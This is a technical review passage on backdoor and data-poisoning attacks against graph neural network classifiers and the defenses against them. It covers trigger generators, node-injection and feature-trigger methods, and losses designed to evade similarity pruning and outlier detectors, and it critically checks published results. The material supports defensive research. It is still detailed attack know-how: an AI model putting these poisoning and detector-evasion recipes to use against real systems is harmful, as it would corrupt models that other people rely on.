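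Neural Cleanse, a defense designed for image classifiers, searches for the smallest single change that moves inputs from all other classes into a given class, and repeats this for every class. A trigger already moves inputs into the target class, so that class should need an unusually small change. The method is unreliable even on images. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), it worked for only one of the tested combinations of network and dataset, even though the trigger was small and fixed.

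Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graphs by measuring how much a replacement subgraph's connections and features differ from the original's. They took 100 molecules from each of Toxicant's two classes and searched for the replacements that would move them into the other class with the least change. One search used the same replacement for every molecule, another let the features vary, and a third let both edges and features vary.

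They then tested the hypothesis that the target class was easier to reach than the other class. They could not reject it for the two universal triggers (p-values of 0.08 or more), so a defender would have grounds for suspicion. They rejected it for GTA (p-values below 0.001), as they did for a clean network.

The paper's explanation is that GTA can give each graph its own shortcut, so no single change works for all of them. This accounts for why the search for one shared replacement failed, but the search that adapted to each molecule failed too. One likely reason is that a small change fitted to a single graph can often fool even a clean network, as in an evasion attack, so an adaptive search would find small changes that lead to every class. The target class was also harder to reach than the other class in the clean network, so a backdoor could make it much easier to reach without making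 it stand out.

GCleaner, the 2024 defense by Zhang and colleagues, looks for the backdoor in the embeddings instead. GTA's triggers may look different from one graph to the next, but the attack loss pulls the embeddings of triggered graphs toward the same region. In the GCleaner experiments, adding GTA triggers raised the average similarity between the embeddings of different graphs from 0.47 to 0.79. In a model without a backdoor, adding triggers raised it only from 0.37 to 0.42.

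The defender trains a generator whose triggers give different graphs similar embeddings, then trains the network to ignore those triggers. On the AIDS dataset, this cut GTA's ASR from 99.0 to 2.0 percent, while accuracy fell from 97.3 to 94.6 percent. On three other datasets, GTA's ASR was below 7 percent after the defense. The defender needs a small set of clean graphs but not knowledge of the target class.

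These experiments used existing attacks without modification. An attacker who knew about GCleaner might try to spread out the triggered embeddings. For node classification, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* includes attackers who retrain their generator against the defense, and their ASR stayed close to zero.

### Adaptive triggers from poisoned data alone

GTA works only if the victim downloads the attacker's network. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who only poisons data can also use adaptive triggers. The trigger in its attack, TRAP, is a handful of edge additions and deletions that can fall anywhere in the graph, rather than a subgraph.

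The attacker trains a surrogate GCN on clean data, then picks graphs from outside the target class, amounting to about 5 percent of the dataset, and changes their labels to the target class. For each of these graphs, the attacker computes how the surrogate's loss on the new label would respond to a change in each entry of the adjacency matrix. Every pair of nodes (u, v) gets a score:

$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{uv}\,(2a_{uv} - 1)$$

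Here $\nabla_{uv}$ is the gradient, and $a_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. If an existing edge has a gradient of 0.3, deleting it should reduce the loss, and its score is 0.3. If a missing edge has a gradient of −0.4, adding it should reduce the loss, and its score is 0.4. The attacker flips the five pairs with the highest scores. After the victim has trained a model on the poisoned data, the attacker repeats the calculation for each new graph.

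Yang and colleagues attacked four architectures: GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which uses attention to weight neighbors. They gave SBA and GTA five-node triggers and allowed them only to poison data. These are the average ASRs over the four architectures:

| Dataset | SBA | GTA | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN (molecules) | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| Fingerprint (fingerprint shapes) | 37% | 62% | 73% |
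| PROTEINS (proteins) | 35% | 54% | 64% |
| WinMal (Windows programs) | 52% | 26% | 68% |

TRAP reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. It also transferred to models with layers twice as wide as the surrogate's, though less evenly, with attack success rates between 44 and 98 percent. Without control of the network, GTA succeeded 16 percent of the time against GraphSAGE on WinMal, compared with 100 percent when Xi and colleagues tampered with the network directly.

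It is unclear how much of TRAP's success comes from the backdoor, because its trigger is an evasion attack on the surrogate and would probably fool some clean models too. Clean models also misclassified 26 to 30 percent of ordinary PROTEINS graphs, so SBA's 35 percent ASR there looks close to no effect. The test sets were also small. PROTEINS had only about 50 triggered graphs, so each one changes the ASR by about 2 points.

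Triggers that transfer between architectures may not transfer between training methods. Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, tested GTA triggers optimized against an ordinary supervised GCN for node classification in Pubmed. The ASR was 88.8 percent on a model of the same kind. It fell to 31.5 percent on GRACE, which learns representations without labels, and to 21.3 percent on GraphPrompt, which adapts a pretrained network by adding learned vectors. With three classes, neither result is better than random guessing.

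Liu and Li replaced the generator with a small library of trigger subgraphs, which they took from the target class and then optimized. For each node, the attacker picks the stored trigger whose representation is most similar to the node's. Averaged over architectures and training methods, this attack succeeded 96 percent of the time on Pubmed, compared with 68 percent for GTA. The less flexible triggers transferred better, perhaps because a generator can overfit to one surrogate.

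### Feature triggers with constraints

A generator may produce features that no real node would have. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, tried to prevent this with an attack called ABARC. For graph classification, it changes only node features, uses a simple rule instead of a trained generator, and needs no surrogate model.

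The attacker picks 20 percent of a graph's nodes at random. For each feature, the attacker computes the average over the graph, adds an offset and gives all the chosen nodes the resulting value. A greedy search makes the offset as large as three constraints allow:

- The cosine similarity between the graph's features before and after the change must exceed a threshold, 0.5 in the main experiments.
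- Each new value must lie within the range already present in the graph.
- Each value must keep its type, so an atomic number remains a whole number.

The experiments assumed an attacker with access to 1 percent of the dataset. They also tested a defense, a version of randomized smoothing that deletes 40 percent of the nodes in each copy of a graph and sets 40 percent of the remaining features to zero. The table gives the ASR on a GCN without and then with this defense. "GTA, edges only" is a version of GTA that leaves the features unchanged.

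| Dataset | SBA | GTA, edges only | GTA | ABARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 98%, 75% | 48%, 48% | 99%, 87% | 99%, 94% |
| PROTEINS | 98%, 70% | 82%, 66% | 100%, 89% | 98%, 96% |
| Fingerprint | 94%, 70% | 84%, 72% | 98%, 88% | 99%, 96% |

GTA lost half its success on AIDS when it could not change features, so the generated features seem to matter more than the generated edges in these molecules. ABARC's resistance to smoothing makes sense because its trigger has no structure to break, and any surviving trigger nodes still carry some of the altered values. If the defender deletes each node with a probability of 40 percent, a three-node trigger that depends on its structure survives intact in only 22 percent of the copies.

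Dong and colleagues' undefended results for the older attacks are surprisingly high. Yang and colleagues measured 33 percent for SBA and 41 percent for GTA on the same 1,113 proteins, also with a GCN, even though their attacker poisoned about 5 percent of the dataset and Dong and colleagues' attacker had access to only about 11 protein graphs. Part of the gap may come from the choice of target class. Dong and colleagues chose the larger class, with 60 percent of the proteins, and do not describe excluding its members from the triggered test graphs. Yang and colleagues chose the smaller class and excluded its members.

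Dong and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse gave similar results for a model backdoored by ABARC and a clean one. Their version of Neural Cleanse searched for one feature change to apply to every node of every graph. This search was poorly matched to ABARC, whose values differ between graphs and affect only a fifth of the nodes.

For node classification, ABARC changes the 30 percent of a node's features that an explainer ranks as most important and deletes the node's links to dissimilar neighbors. Its attack success rate was at least 95.8 percent on two citation networks and Flickr when the attacker had access to 5 percent of the data. Deleting links requires more control than changing only a node's own features.

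The constraints still allow changes that are easy to detect. In the paper's example, the attacker alters two atoms in a ten-atom molecule. Each atom's features include its two-dimensional coordinates, and the rule gives both atoms the same values, so they end up at the same point. A simple validity check would catch this. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints ignore chemical rules such as valence, which limits the bonds an atom can form, and that ABARC cannot reach a high ASR when it has to follow those rules. They suggest that defenders use such rules to filter training data, though each kind of graph would need its own filter.

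## Node classification: injected nodes, altered features and message passing

Graph classifiers pool all the nodes of a graph, so a trigger can work almost anywhere in it. A node classifier uses only a node's surroundings, so the attacker has to place the trigger close to the node they want mislabeled. Most attacks use node injection, in which the attacker creates new nodes, such as fake accounts, and links them to the target node. Others use a feature trigger, in which the attacker edits the target node's own attributes and leaves the edges unchanged.

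### How far a trigger reaches

A K-layer network classifies a node using only the nodes within K edges of it, and most of the networks in these experiments have two layers. In a two-layer network, an injected node's features reach only the attacked node and its direct neighbors. If an attacker adds a long chain of injected nodes, those more than two edges from the attacked node contribute no features to its prediction.

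GCNs are a small exception because they give a node's features less weight the more links it has. A new link to the attacked node therefore slightly changes the representations of nodes two edges away from it, even though the fake account's features never reach them.

### A trigger's weight in one layer

Suppose an attacker links a fake account to a user with four friends. The user now has five neighbors, so $\tilde{d}_v = 6$ once the user is counted too. The fake account has no other links, so $\tilde{d}_t = 2$. In the GCN formula, the fake account's features and the user's own get these weights:

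$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6 \times 2}} \approx 0.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.17$$

The fake account also gets more weight than a real friend, because GCNs give less weight to neighbors with many links. This happens to favor new accounts. A friend with four links gets a weight of 1/√(6 × 5), or 0.18.

If the user has 40 friends instead, the fake account's weight falls to 1/√(42 × 2), or 0.11. This is still more than four times the weight of the user's own features, but the 40 friends together have a weight of about 2.8. The fake account's share of the total drops from 24 percent to 4 percent, so users with more friends should be harder to attack.

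The layer multiplies the weight by the trigger's features and by the learned matrix W, so an attacker who can choose any feature values can make up for a low weight with large values. This is not possible when every feature must be 0 or 1, as in Cora.

Adding more fake accounts does not always help the attacker. Suppose the attacker creates three, links them in a triangle and connects one of them to the user with four friends. The connecting account now has three links, so its weight falls to 1/√(6 × 4), or 0.20. The other two are two edges away, so they contribute nothing in this layer.

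### What a second layer adds

If we ignore the nonlinear function σ, a second layer multiplies the weights along each two-step path and adds up the products. The features of a single fake account can stay in place for one layer and then cross to the user, or cross first and then stay, so their total weight is 0.29 × 0.50 + 0.29 × 0.17, or 0.19. The user's own features also travel to each neighbor and back, which raises their weight to 0.24, so the fake account no longer outweighs the user after two layers.

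The table gives the total weight of several triggers, assuming that each ordinary neighbor has four links.

| Trigger | 4 neighbors, one layer | 4 neighbors, two layers | 40 neighbors, one layer | 40 neighbors, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One injected node | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Triangle, attached by one edge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Three injected nodes, each attached | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
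| Altered features, no new nodes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The number of edges into the attacked node matters more than the number of trigger nodes. Three trigger nodes attached separately have more than twice the weight of three joined in a triangle and attached by one edge, but the attacker needs three suspicious links instead of one. If the trigger instead alters the features of an attacked node with 40 neighbors, those features have almost no weight after one layer. After two layers, they have three times the weight of an injected node, because every neighbor passes some of them back.

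*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* describes both kinds of trigger with one formula, which also leaves out the nonlinear function. The change in the attacked node's representation is

$$\Delta h_v = \sum_u (\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu})\,x_u + \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\,\Delta x_u$$

where $\pi_{vu}$ and $\pi'_{vu}$ are the total weights of node u before and after the attack, $x_u$ is its original feature vector and $\Delta x_u$ is the attacker's change to it. Injected nodes and edges act through the first sum and altered features through the second.

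The change must also point in a useful direction. For a small change to make the target class more likely, it must satisfy

$$(w_{y_t} - \bar{w}_v) \cdot \Delta h_v > 0$$

where $w_{y_t}$ contains the classifier's weights for the target class and $\bar{w}_v$ is the average of the weights for all classes, in proportion to their current predicted probabilities. An evasion attacker can only adjust $\Delta h_v$. A backdoor attacker can also use the poisoned examples to teach the model weights that reward the trigger.

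*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* argues that any trigger strong enough to change a prediction needs either many nodes or a few very influential ones. On OGB-arxiv, GTA's trigger nodes stood out for their influence because hiding their features sharply changed the predictions for their neighbors. DPGBA's trigger nodes stood out because a model could reconstruct their features unusually well from the nodes around them.

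### Spillover and GTA's results

A trigger also affects the attacked node's neighbors. In the two-layer example, the fake account's weight for each of the user's four friends is 0.18 × 0.29, or about 0.05, roughly a quarter of its weight for the user. This could change an uncertain prediction but would rarely change a confident one.

When Xi and colleagues applied GTA to node classification, their attacker replaced an existing subgraph with a generated trigger and tried to change the label of every unlabeled node within K edges of it. Most attackers consider such changes to surrounding nodes an unwanted side effect. The attacker also had access to the classifier, unlike in graph classification. Xi and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random subgraphs in each of two networks, one of Bitcoin transactions labeled legitimate or illicit and one of Facebook pages of four types.

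| | Bitcoin | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, complete subgraph with shared features | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| ASR, optimized universal trigger | 68.6% | 59.6% |
| ASR, GTA | 89.7% | 69.1% |
| GTA's reduction in accuracy on other nodes | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

The last row covers only nodes more than K edges from the trigger, so non-target nodes closer to it that are misclassified count as attack successes rather than damage.

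Xi and colleagues suggest that the ASR was lower on Facebook because its features are binary, which limits how much the attacker can change them. Another possible reason is that Facebook pages have about 17 links on average and Bitcoin transactions about 7, so message passing combines a trigger's features with those of more neighbors on Facebook. The two experiments also used different architectures, so their results can't be used to separate these explanations.

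About 27 percent of the Bitcoin nodes and 10 percent of the Facebook nodes already belong to the target class. If the attacked regions had the same proportions and all nodes already in the target class counted as successes, the attack success rate among the remaining nodes would be about 86 percent for Bitcoin and 66 percent for Facebook.

As the trigger grew from 3 to 15 nodes, the ASR first rose and then fell slightly. Xi and colleagues explain this by saying that a larger trigger has more influence, but the number of nodes within K edges grows faster. This agrees with the calculation above, since the trigger's influence on the outermost nodes is only a product of several small weights. On Bitcoin, larger triggers sometimes lowered the ASR when the attacker could change only 1 percent of each trigger node's features, but raised it when the attacker could change 50 percent.

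### Attacks that change only features

Xu and colleagues tested a simple feature trigger in 2021. For 15 percent of the labeled training nodes, they set 10 percent of each node's features to 1 and changed its label to the target class. Against a GAT, the ASR was 84 to 86 percent on Cora and 95 to 96 percent on CiteSeer, another citation network. Altering random features worked about as well as altering those that an explainer ranked as most or least important.

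This trigger would be easy to spot because it adds 143 words to a Cora paper, while an average paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 words in Cora's vocabulary.

*A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) compared triggers made from the largest feature values found in the target class with triggers made from the smallest values and from random ones. The largest values gave the highest attack success rate, and changing more features also raised it.

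Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, developed a more selective attack. The attacker first trains a model on clean data and uses it to make two choices:

- The poisoned nodes are unlabeled nodes about which the model is uncertain, with an equal number from each predicted class. Ding and colleagues reason that the original features of such nodes compete less with the trigger.
- The altered features are those that contribute most to the clean model's predictions over all labeled nodes. The attacker may change 2 percent of the features or five, whichever is more, so about 29 on Cora, 10 on Pubmed and 5 on OGB-arxiv.

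A generator then computes new values for these features from the node's neighborhood. Without this information, the ASR fell by 22 percentage points on Cora, 4 on Pubmed and 1 on OGB-arxiv. The neighbors' features make up much of the sum the network computes, so a generator that receives them can produce values that offset them.

Ding and colleagues compared SPEAR with three injection attacks that used three-node triggers. All four attacks poisoned less than 1 percent of the training nodes. In each cell, the first number is the ASR on an undefended GCN, and the second is the lowest ASR under any of three defenses. One defense deletes edges between dissimilar nodes (Prune), another removes outliers, and the third looks for predictions that change when random edges are removed (RIGBD).

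| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 91.8%, 0% | 92.5%, 0% | 75.0%, 0% |
| UGBA | 96.1%, 0% | 93.2%, 0% | 97.4%, 0% |
| DPGBA | 95.7%, 0% | 95.6%, 0% | 94.7%, 0% |
| SPEAR | 98.9%, 91.6% | 95.0%, 92.0% | 97.0%, 88.9% |

Against undefended models, SPEAR did about as well as the best injection attacks. Its advantage is that it has no trigger edge for a defense to find or cut. Pruning can even help the attacker, because a node that loses its neighbors depends more on its own altered features. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, the Prune defense raised SPEAR's attack success rate on three of four datasets, including from 96.6 to 98.9 percent on OGB-arxiv.

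### Access and traces

To inject nodes, an attacker must be able to create them and link them to others, which is easy in some networks. Anyone can write a paper that cites an existing one, and on many social networks anyone can follow a stranger. Editing another author's published paper or another user's profile is much harder.

An attacker who alters features must be able to edit them on two sets of nodes, first the training nodes and later the nodes that the model should mislabel. Criminals can edit their own profiles, but SPEAR chooses the nodes it poisons from the entire unlabeled training set, and a real attacker might control none of the chosen nodes. Attackers also cannot change some features. Ding and colleagues give the example of credit records, and their method lets the attacker exclude such features.

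The two kinds of attack leave different traces. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbors, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Poisoned by GTA | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
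| GTA's trigger nodes | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Poisoned by SPEAR | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

GTA's trigger nodes hardly resemble their neighbors in any of the networks. SPEAR adds no nodes, but on OGB-arxiv it makes the poisoned nodes themselves unlike their neighbors. Changing 5 of 128 features can have such a large effect only if the new values are large compared with the rest, so checking the range of each feature might catch many of the poisoned nodes.

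SPEAR includes a penalty meant to keep altered features similar to the originals. The published formula has the wrong sign, so it rewards dissimilarity instead. This may be only a misprint, but the changes measured on OGB-arxiv were far from subtle. On Flickr, however, SPEAR's poisoned nodes were almost as similar to their neighbors as clean nodes were.

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* uses these mismatches in a defense called CoGBD. The defender trains a model to reconstruct each node's features and those of its neighborhood, and treats the 3 percent of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors as suspicious. The defender then trains the final classifier to be less confident in the labels of these nodes. CoGBD reduced SPEAR's ASR to 7.3 percent on Pubmed and to zero on the other three datasets, while RIGBD left it between 62 and 100 percent.

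On OGB-arxiv, CoGBD marked 3 percent of the training graph, about 4,000 nodes, as suspicious. These included all 565 nodes poisoned by SPEAR, but roughly six of every seven suspicious nodes were clean. Accuracy did not drop, partly because the training adjusts each node's influence according to its reconstruction error.

### Graphs with several types of nodes

Many real networks are heterogeneous, meaning they contain more than one type of node. DBLP, for example, links authors to papers, and papers to terms and conferences. Comparing neighbors' features is less useful in these graphs, because an author's features and a paper's features may describe different things.

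*HeteroHBA* (December 2025) attacks heterogeneous graphs by injecting nodes. To make a model trained on DBLP place an author in the wrong research field, an attacker could add a fake paper under the author's name and link it to terms and conferences typical of the target field. A network with at least two layers then passes the genuine features of those terms and conferences to the author through the fake paper.

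The attacker builds the trigger in four steps:

1. Collect the nodes that lie two edges from members of the target class, such as the terms in their papers.
2. Train a surrogate model on clean data and keep the nodes with the most influence on its predictions for the target class.
3. Use a generator to compute the new node's features and choose its links. The number of links of each type is the 90th percentile for existing nodes, which gives the new node many connections without making it an obvious hub.
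4. Adjust the features until their distribution resembles that of real nodes of the same type.

The experiments poisoned 5 percent of the nodes of the type being classified. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over three architectures and three target classes. CGBA is a clean-label attack that changes only features, and HGBA is an earlier attack on heterogeneous graphs that adds fixed patterns of edges.

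| Dataset | Nodes to classify | CGBA | HGBA | *HeteroHBA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Papers | 40% | 54% | 98% |
| DBLP | Authors | 26% | 34% | 98% |
| IMDB | Movies | 58% | 64% | 96% |

*HeteroHBA* concludes that feature-based attacks are ineffective on heterogeneous graphs, but its comparison is too narrow to support this. CGBA is at a separate disadvantage because it never changes a training label, and the experiments do not include SPEAR.

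Some of the accuracy results also need correction. For one architecture on IMDB, the paper reports that the backdoor raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for one target class. The clean model's accuracy was 79.1 percent, so the backdoored model would have scored above 100 percent.

The main defense in *HeteroHBA* divides the nodes of each type into two clusters. If the clusters are far apart, the defender isolates the smaller one and relabels the nodes that were linked to it. The attack still had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 81 percent, which is unsurprising because it adjusts its features to avoid forming a separate cluster. Removing outliers worked somewhat better on IMDB, lowering the ASR to between 68 and 73 percent. *HeteroHBA* acknowledges that perturbing edges can noticeably weaken the attack. Dropping the edge between the fake paper node and the author would cut off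 that node and everything linked to it.

### When a clean model falls for the trigger

A high ASR does not prove that the model contains a backdoor. In the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, DPGBA's triggers had an ASR on clean models of 34.7 percent for Cora and 5.4 percent for OGB-arxiv.

With the same numbers of poisoned nodes, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* measured DPGBA's full ASR at 96.6 percent on Cora and 96.8 percent on OGB-arxiv. Together, the two papers suggest that poisoning adds about 62 percentage points on Cora and 91 on OGB-arxiv. Most of DPGBA's ASR therefore comes from the backdoor, though over a third of its ASR on Cora would remain without one.

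The trigger's share of that remainder depends on the target class. Each of Cora's classes contains between 7 and 30 percent of its papers. If the target class was the largest and the test included its members, an accurate model would assign about 30 percent of the nodes to it without any trigger, and the trigger would have added only about 5 percentage points. The trigger's effect would be much larger if the target class was the smallest.

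The same question matters more for SPEAR and *HeteroHBA*, because both use a clean model to design their triggers. SPEAR alters the features that model relies on most, while *HeteroHBA* links the attacked node to genuine evidence for the target class. Either trigger might fool a model that has never seen a poisoned example, and neither paper's main experiments test this.

SPEAR's attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 89 percent on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv when the attacker poisoned only 0.05 percent of the training graph, which is about eight nodes on Pubmed. Eight examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, but the ASR could also be this high if the triggers worked mainly as an evasion attack.

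## Triggers that resemble their surroundings, and defenses that prune or filter the graph

Papers on node injection often call their triggers "unnoticeable" or "in-distribution", meaning only that the triggers pass one particular automated check. Attacks built to pass one check have often failed another.

### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

GTA trains its generator only to change predictions, so its trigger nodes hardly resemble the nodes they attach to. Dai and colleagues used this difference in a defense called Prune, which computes the cosine similarity between the features of the two nodes joined by each edge and deletes the 10 percent of edges with the lowest similarity. A stricter version, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of the nodes that the deleted edges joined, because a poisoned node keeps its false label after losing its trigger. In a first test on OGB-arxiv, with 2,400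 poisoned nodes and a GraphSAGE model, Prune lowered GTA's ASR from 94.8 to 1.4 percent, and Prune+LD lowered it to 0.04 percent.

The same paper introduced an attack that passes this test, UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack). Its generator takes the features of the node under attack and computes the features and edges of a small trigger. During training, the attacker adds a penalty for dissimilar edges:

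$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v}\ \sum_{(j,k)} \max\bigl(0,\ T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\bigr)$$

Here v runs over the nodes of the graph, and (j, k) runs over the edges inside v's trigger and the edge that attaches it to v. T is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts without a penalty. With T at 0.8, the value used on OGB-arxiv, an edge with similarity 0.6 adds 0.2 to the penalty and an edge with similarity 0.85 adds nothing. The sum covers every node, not just the poisoned ones, because the trigger must later suit nodes the attacker has not yet seen.

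As in GTA, the attacker alternates between training the surrogate and training the generator. The surrogate trains on the poisoned graph for five steps, and then the generator takes one step to reduce the sum of the surrogate's loss on the target class and a multiple of the penalty. UGBA withstood Prune+LD only when T was above roughly 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. These values are close to the similarity cutoffs below which the defense deleted edges on the two graphs, so the attacker only had to exceed the defender's cutoff.

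UGBA also chooses which nodes to poison. GTA picks them at random, which wastes much of a small budget: on OGB-arxiv its ASR was 37.4 percent with 80 poisoned nodes. A UGBA attacker trains a GCN on the labeled nodes, sorts the unlabeled nodes by predicted class, and groups the representations within each class except the target class into clusters. Every cluster contributes the same number of poisoned nodes. With 160 poisoned nodes and 39 non-target classes, that is about four nodes per class. Within a cluster, each node gets a score:

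$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

where $h_v$ is the node's representation, $h_c$ is the center of the cluster, deg(v) is the number of links and λ sets how much they count. Dai and colleagues want nodes close to the center, because these are the most typical. They also want to avoid nodes with many links, because a false label there could harm predictions for many neighbors and expose the attack. Both aims call for low scores, but the paper says to select the nodes with the highest scores. This may be a slip in the text, but anyone who followed it literally would poison atypical, well-connected nodes. In the experiments, replacing the selection step with a random choice lowered the ASR and made it more variable.

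The table gives the ASR without a defense, with Prune and with Prune+LD. Each figure is an average over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3%, 17.6%, 18.4% | 97.0%, 98.9%, 95.3% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 86.6%, 28.1%, 22.0% | 92.3%, 92.9%, 93.1% |
| Flickr | 80 | 88.6%, 0%, 0% | 97.4%, 90.3%, 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0%, 0.01%, 0.03% | 96.6%, 93.1%, 91.0% |

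Prune defeats GTA but barely affects UGBA. GTA's remaining ASR on Cora and Pubmed may come largely from test nodes that already belong to the target class. UGBA needs a trigger of more than one node to be reliable. On OGB-arxiv, a one-node trigger had an ASR of 83.0 percent without a defense and 65.2 percent under Prune+LD, while a two-node trigger had 94.0 percent under Prune+LD.

### Removing outliers

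Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two feature vectors. A real node with features (1, 2) and a trigger node with features (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, even though the trigger node adds ten times as much to a neighbor's sum. Training therefore pushes UGBA's generator toward large values. When Zhang and Dai plotted the features of Pubmed's nodes in two dimensions, the triggers of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the real nodes.

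They therefore tested outlier detection with DOMINANT, an existing graph autoencoder, which compresses each node into a short vector and then reconstructs the node's features and links from it. Because nearly all the nodes it trains on are genuine, it reconstructs ordinary nodes well and unusual ones badly. The defender removes the 3 percent of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors before training the classifier, and applies the same cutoff to nodes that arrive later. This reduced the ASR of GTA and UGBA to zero on all four datasets.

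The zeros on Cora and Pubmed are surprising, because nodes that already belong to the target class should still count as successes after their triggers are gone. The test may have counted an attack as a failure whenever the filter removed its trigger. When *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* repeated the experiment, outlier detection left GTA with an ASR of 60 percent on Cora and 40 percent on Pubmed. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, outlier detection again reduced the ASR of both attacks to almost zero.

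Zhang and Dai answered their own defense with DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack). The attacker trains the trigger generator against a detector, a two-layer GCN that tries to tell real nodes from generated ones:

$$\min_{g}\ \max_{d}\ \ \mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - f_d(t)\bigr)$$

$f_d$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that a node is real, $V_s$ is a set of real nodes, and $t$ ranges over the generated triggers. The detector adjusts its weights $d$ to increase the expression, and the generator adjusts its weights $g$ to decrease it. After many rounds, the triggers resemble the nodes in $V_s$.

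Real graphs also contain outliers. A detector trained on all the real nodes would learn to accept them, and the generator could pass by imitating them. The attacker therefore first runs an autoencoder on the clean graph and keeps only nodes with ordinary reconstruction errors in $V_s$.

Typical-looking triggers have a drawback for the attacker, since a model finds it harder to pick them out and associate them with the target class. With the detector alone, the attack did not match the success of GTA and UGBA. DPGBA adds two further losses to compensate:

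- An attack loss trains the generator to make the surrogate predict the target class. It gives each node a weight of exp(−p), where p is the probability that the surrogate already assigns to the target class. A node at p = 0.1 therefore counts more than twice as much as one at p = 0.9, which directs training toward the nodes that resist the attack.
- A memorization loss makes the surrogate's representations of different triggered nodes similar to one another. It also pulls them toward those of genuine target-class nodes and away from those of other classes.

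The generator minimizes a weighted sum of all three. In each round, the surrogate takes one training step and the detector takes 20. Training on OGB-arxiv took 61 seconds, compared with 42 for UGBA.

The DPGBA triggers still had an ASR above 90 percent on every dataset after outlier detection. They also evaded five other graph outlier detectors, with ASRs between 90.9 and 98.6 percent on a GCN, so their success was not specific to DOMINANT. Without the adversarial detector, outlier detection removed almost all the triggers.

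These detectors do not check whether a feature value is possible. Cora's features should all be 0 or 1, but the published generators of UGBA and DPGBA round only the edges, so a simple validity check could reject many of their triggers.

The memorization loss may leave another trace because it is designed to give triggered nodes similar representations. GCleaner, the defense for graph classifiers described earlier, exploits this kind of similarity in GTA. A filter that uses only input features would not detect this similarity.

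### Do any triggers pass both tests?

Most comparisons also include two defenses designed for adversarial changes to graphs in general rather than for backdoors. GNNGuard gives an edge less weight when its endpoints are dissimilar, drops edges whose endpoints are least similar, and adjusts these weights during message passing. RobustGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector and gives less weight to neighbors whose distributions are wide, on the theory that an attack makes a node's representation less certain.

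GNNGuard helped against evasion attacks. In the UGBA experiments on OGB-arxiv, two attacks that inject nodes only at test time succeeded about 42 percent of the time against GNNGuard, while UGBA succeeded 97 percent of the time. Against RobustGCN, the same two attacks succeeded 74 percent of the time and UGBA 95 percent.

The next table shows ASRs on OGB-arxiv from two papers. The first number in each cell comes from Zhang and colleagues, who proposed RIGBD, a defense that looks for unstable predictions. The second comes from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*. Both papers describe attacks with 565 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers.

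| Attack | No defense | Prune | Outlier detection | GNNGuard | RobustGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75.3%, 92.7% | 0.01%, 0.09% | 0.01%, 0% | 0.04%, 1.1% | 71.0%, 86.9% |
| UGBA | 98.8%, 99.1% | 93.1%, 92.7% | 0.01%, 0.04% | 95.2%, 78.7% | 90.4%, 94.9% |
| DPGBA | 95.6%, 96.8% | 90.5%, 0.2% | 93.3%, 96.9% | 94.7%, 96.8% | 90.1%, 96.6% |

The papers agree on most of this table but differ widely on DPGBA under Prune. The likely reason is that Zhang and Dai modified DPGBA for this test. According to an appendix to their paper, they added UGBA's similarity penalty, and the modified attack kept an ASR of 90.4 percent on OGB-arxiv. Zhang and colleagues report almost the same figures for DPGBA under Prune on three datasets. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* describes DPGBA without the penalty and measures an average similarity of only 0.09 between its trigger nodes and their neighborhoods,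 compared with 0.83 for clean nodes. Such triggers should fail a similarity test, and Prune did cut the ASR to 21 percent on Cora and 41 percent on Pubmed, though it stayed at 92 percent on Flickr.

The appendix puts the Prune results beside results for outlier detection, but the outlier detection results are identical to those for DPGBA without the similarity penalty, so the two sets probably describe different versions of the attack. It is therefore unclear whether one trigger can pass both tests. An attacker could in principle satisfy both constraints, but each one narrows the choice of features.

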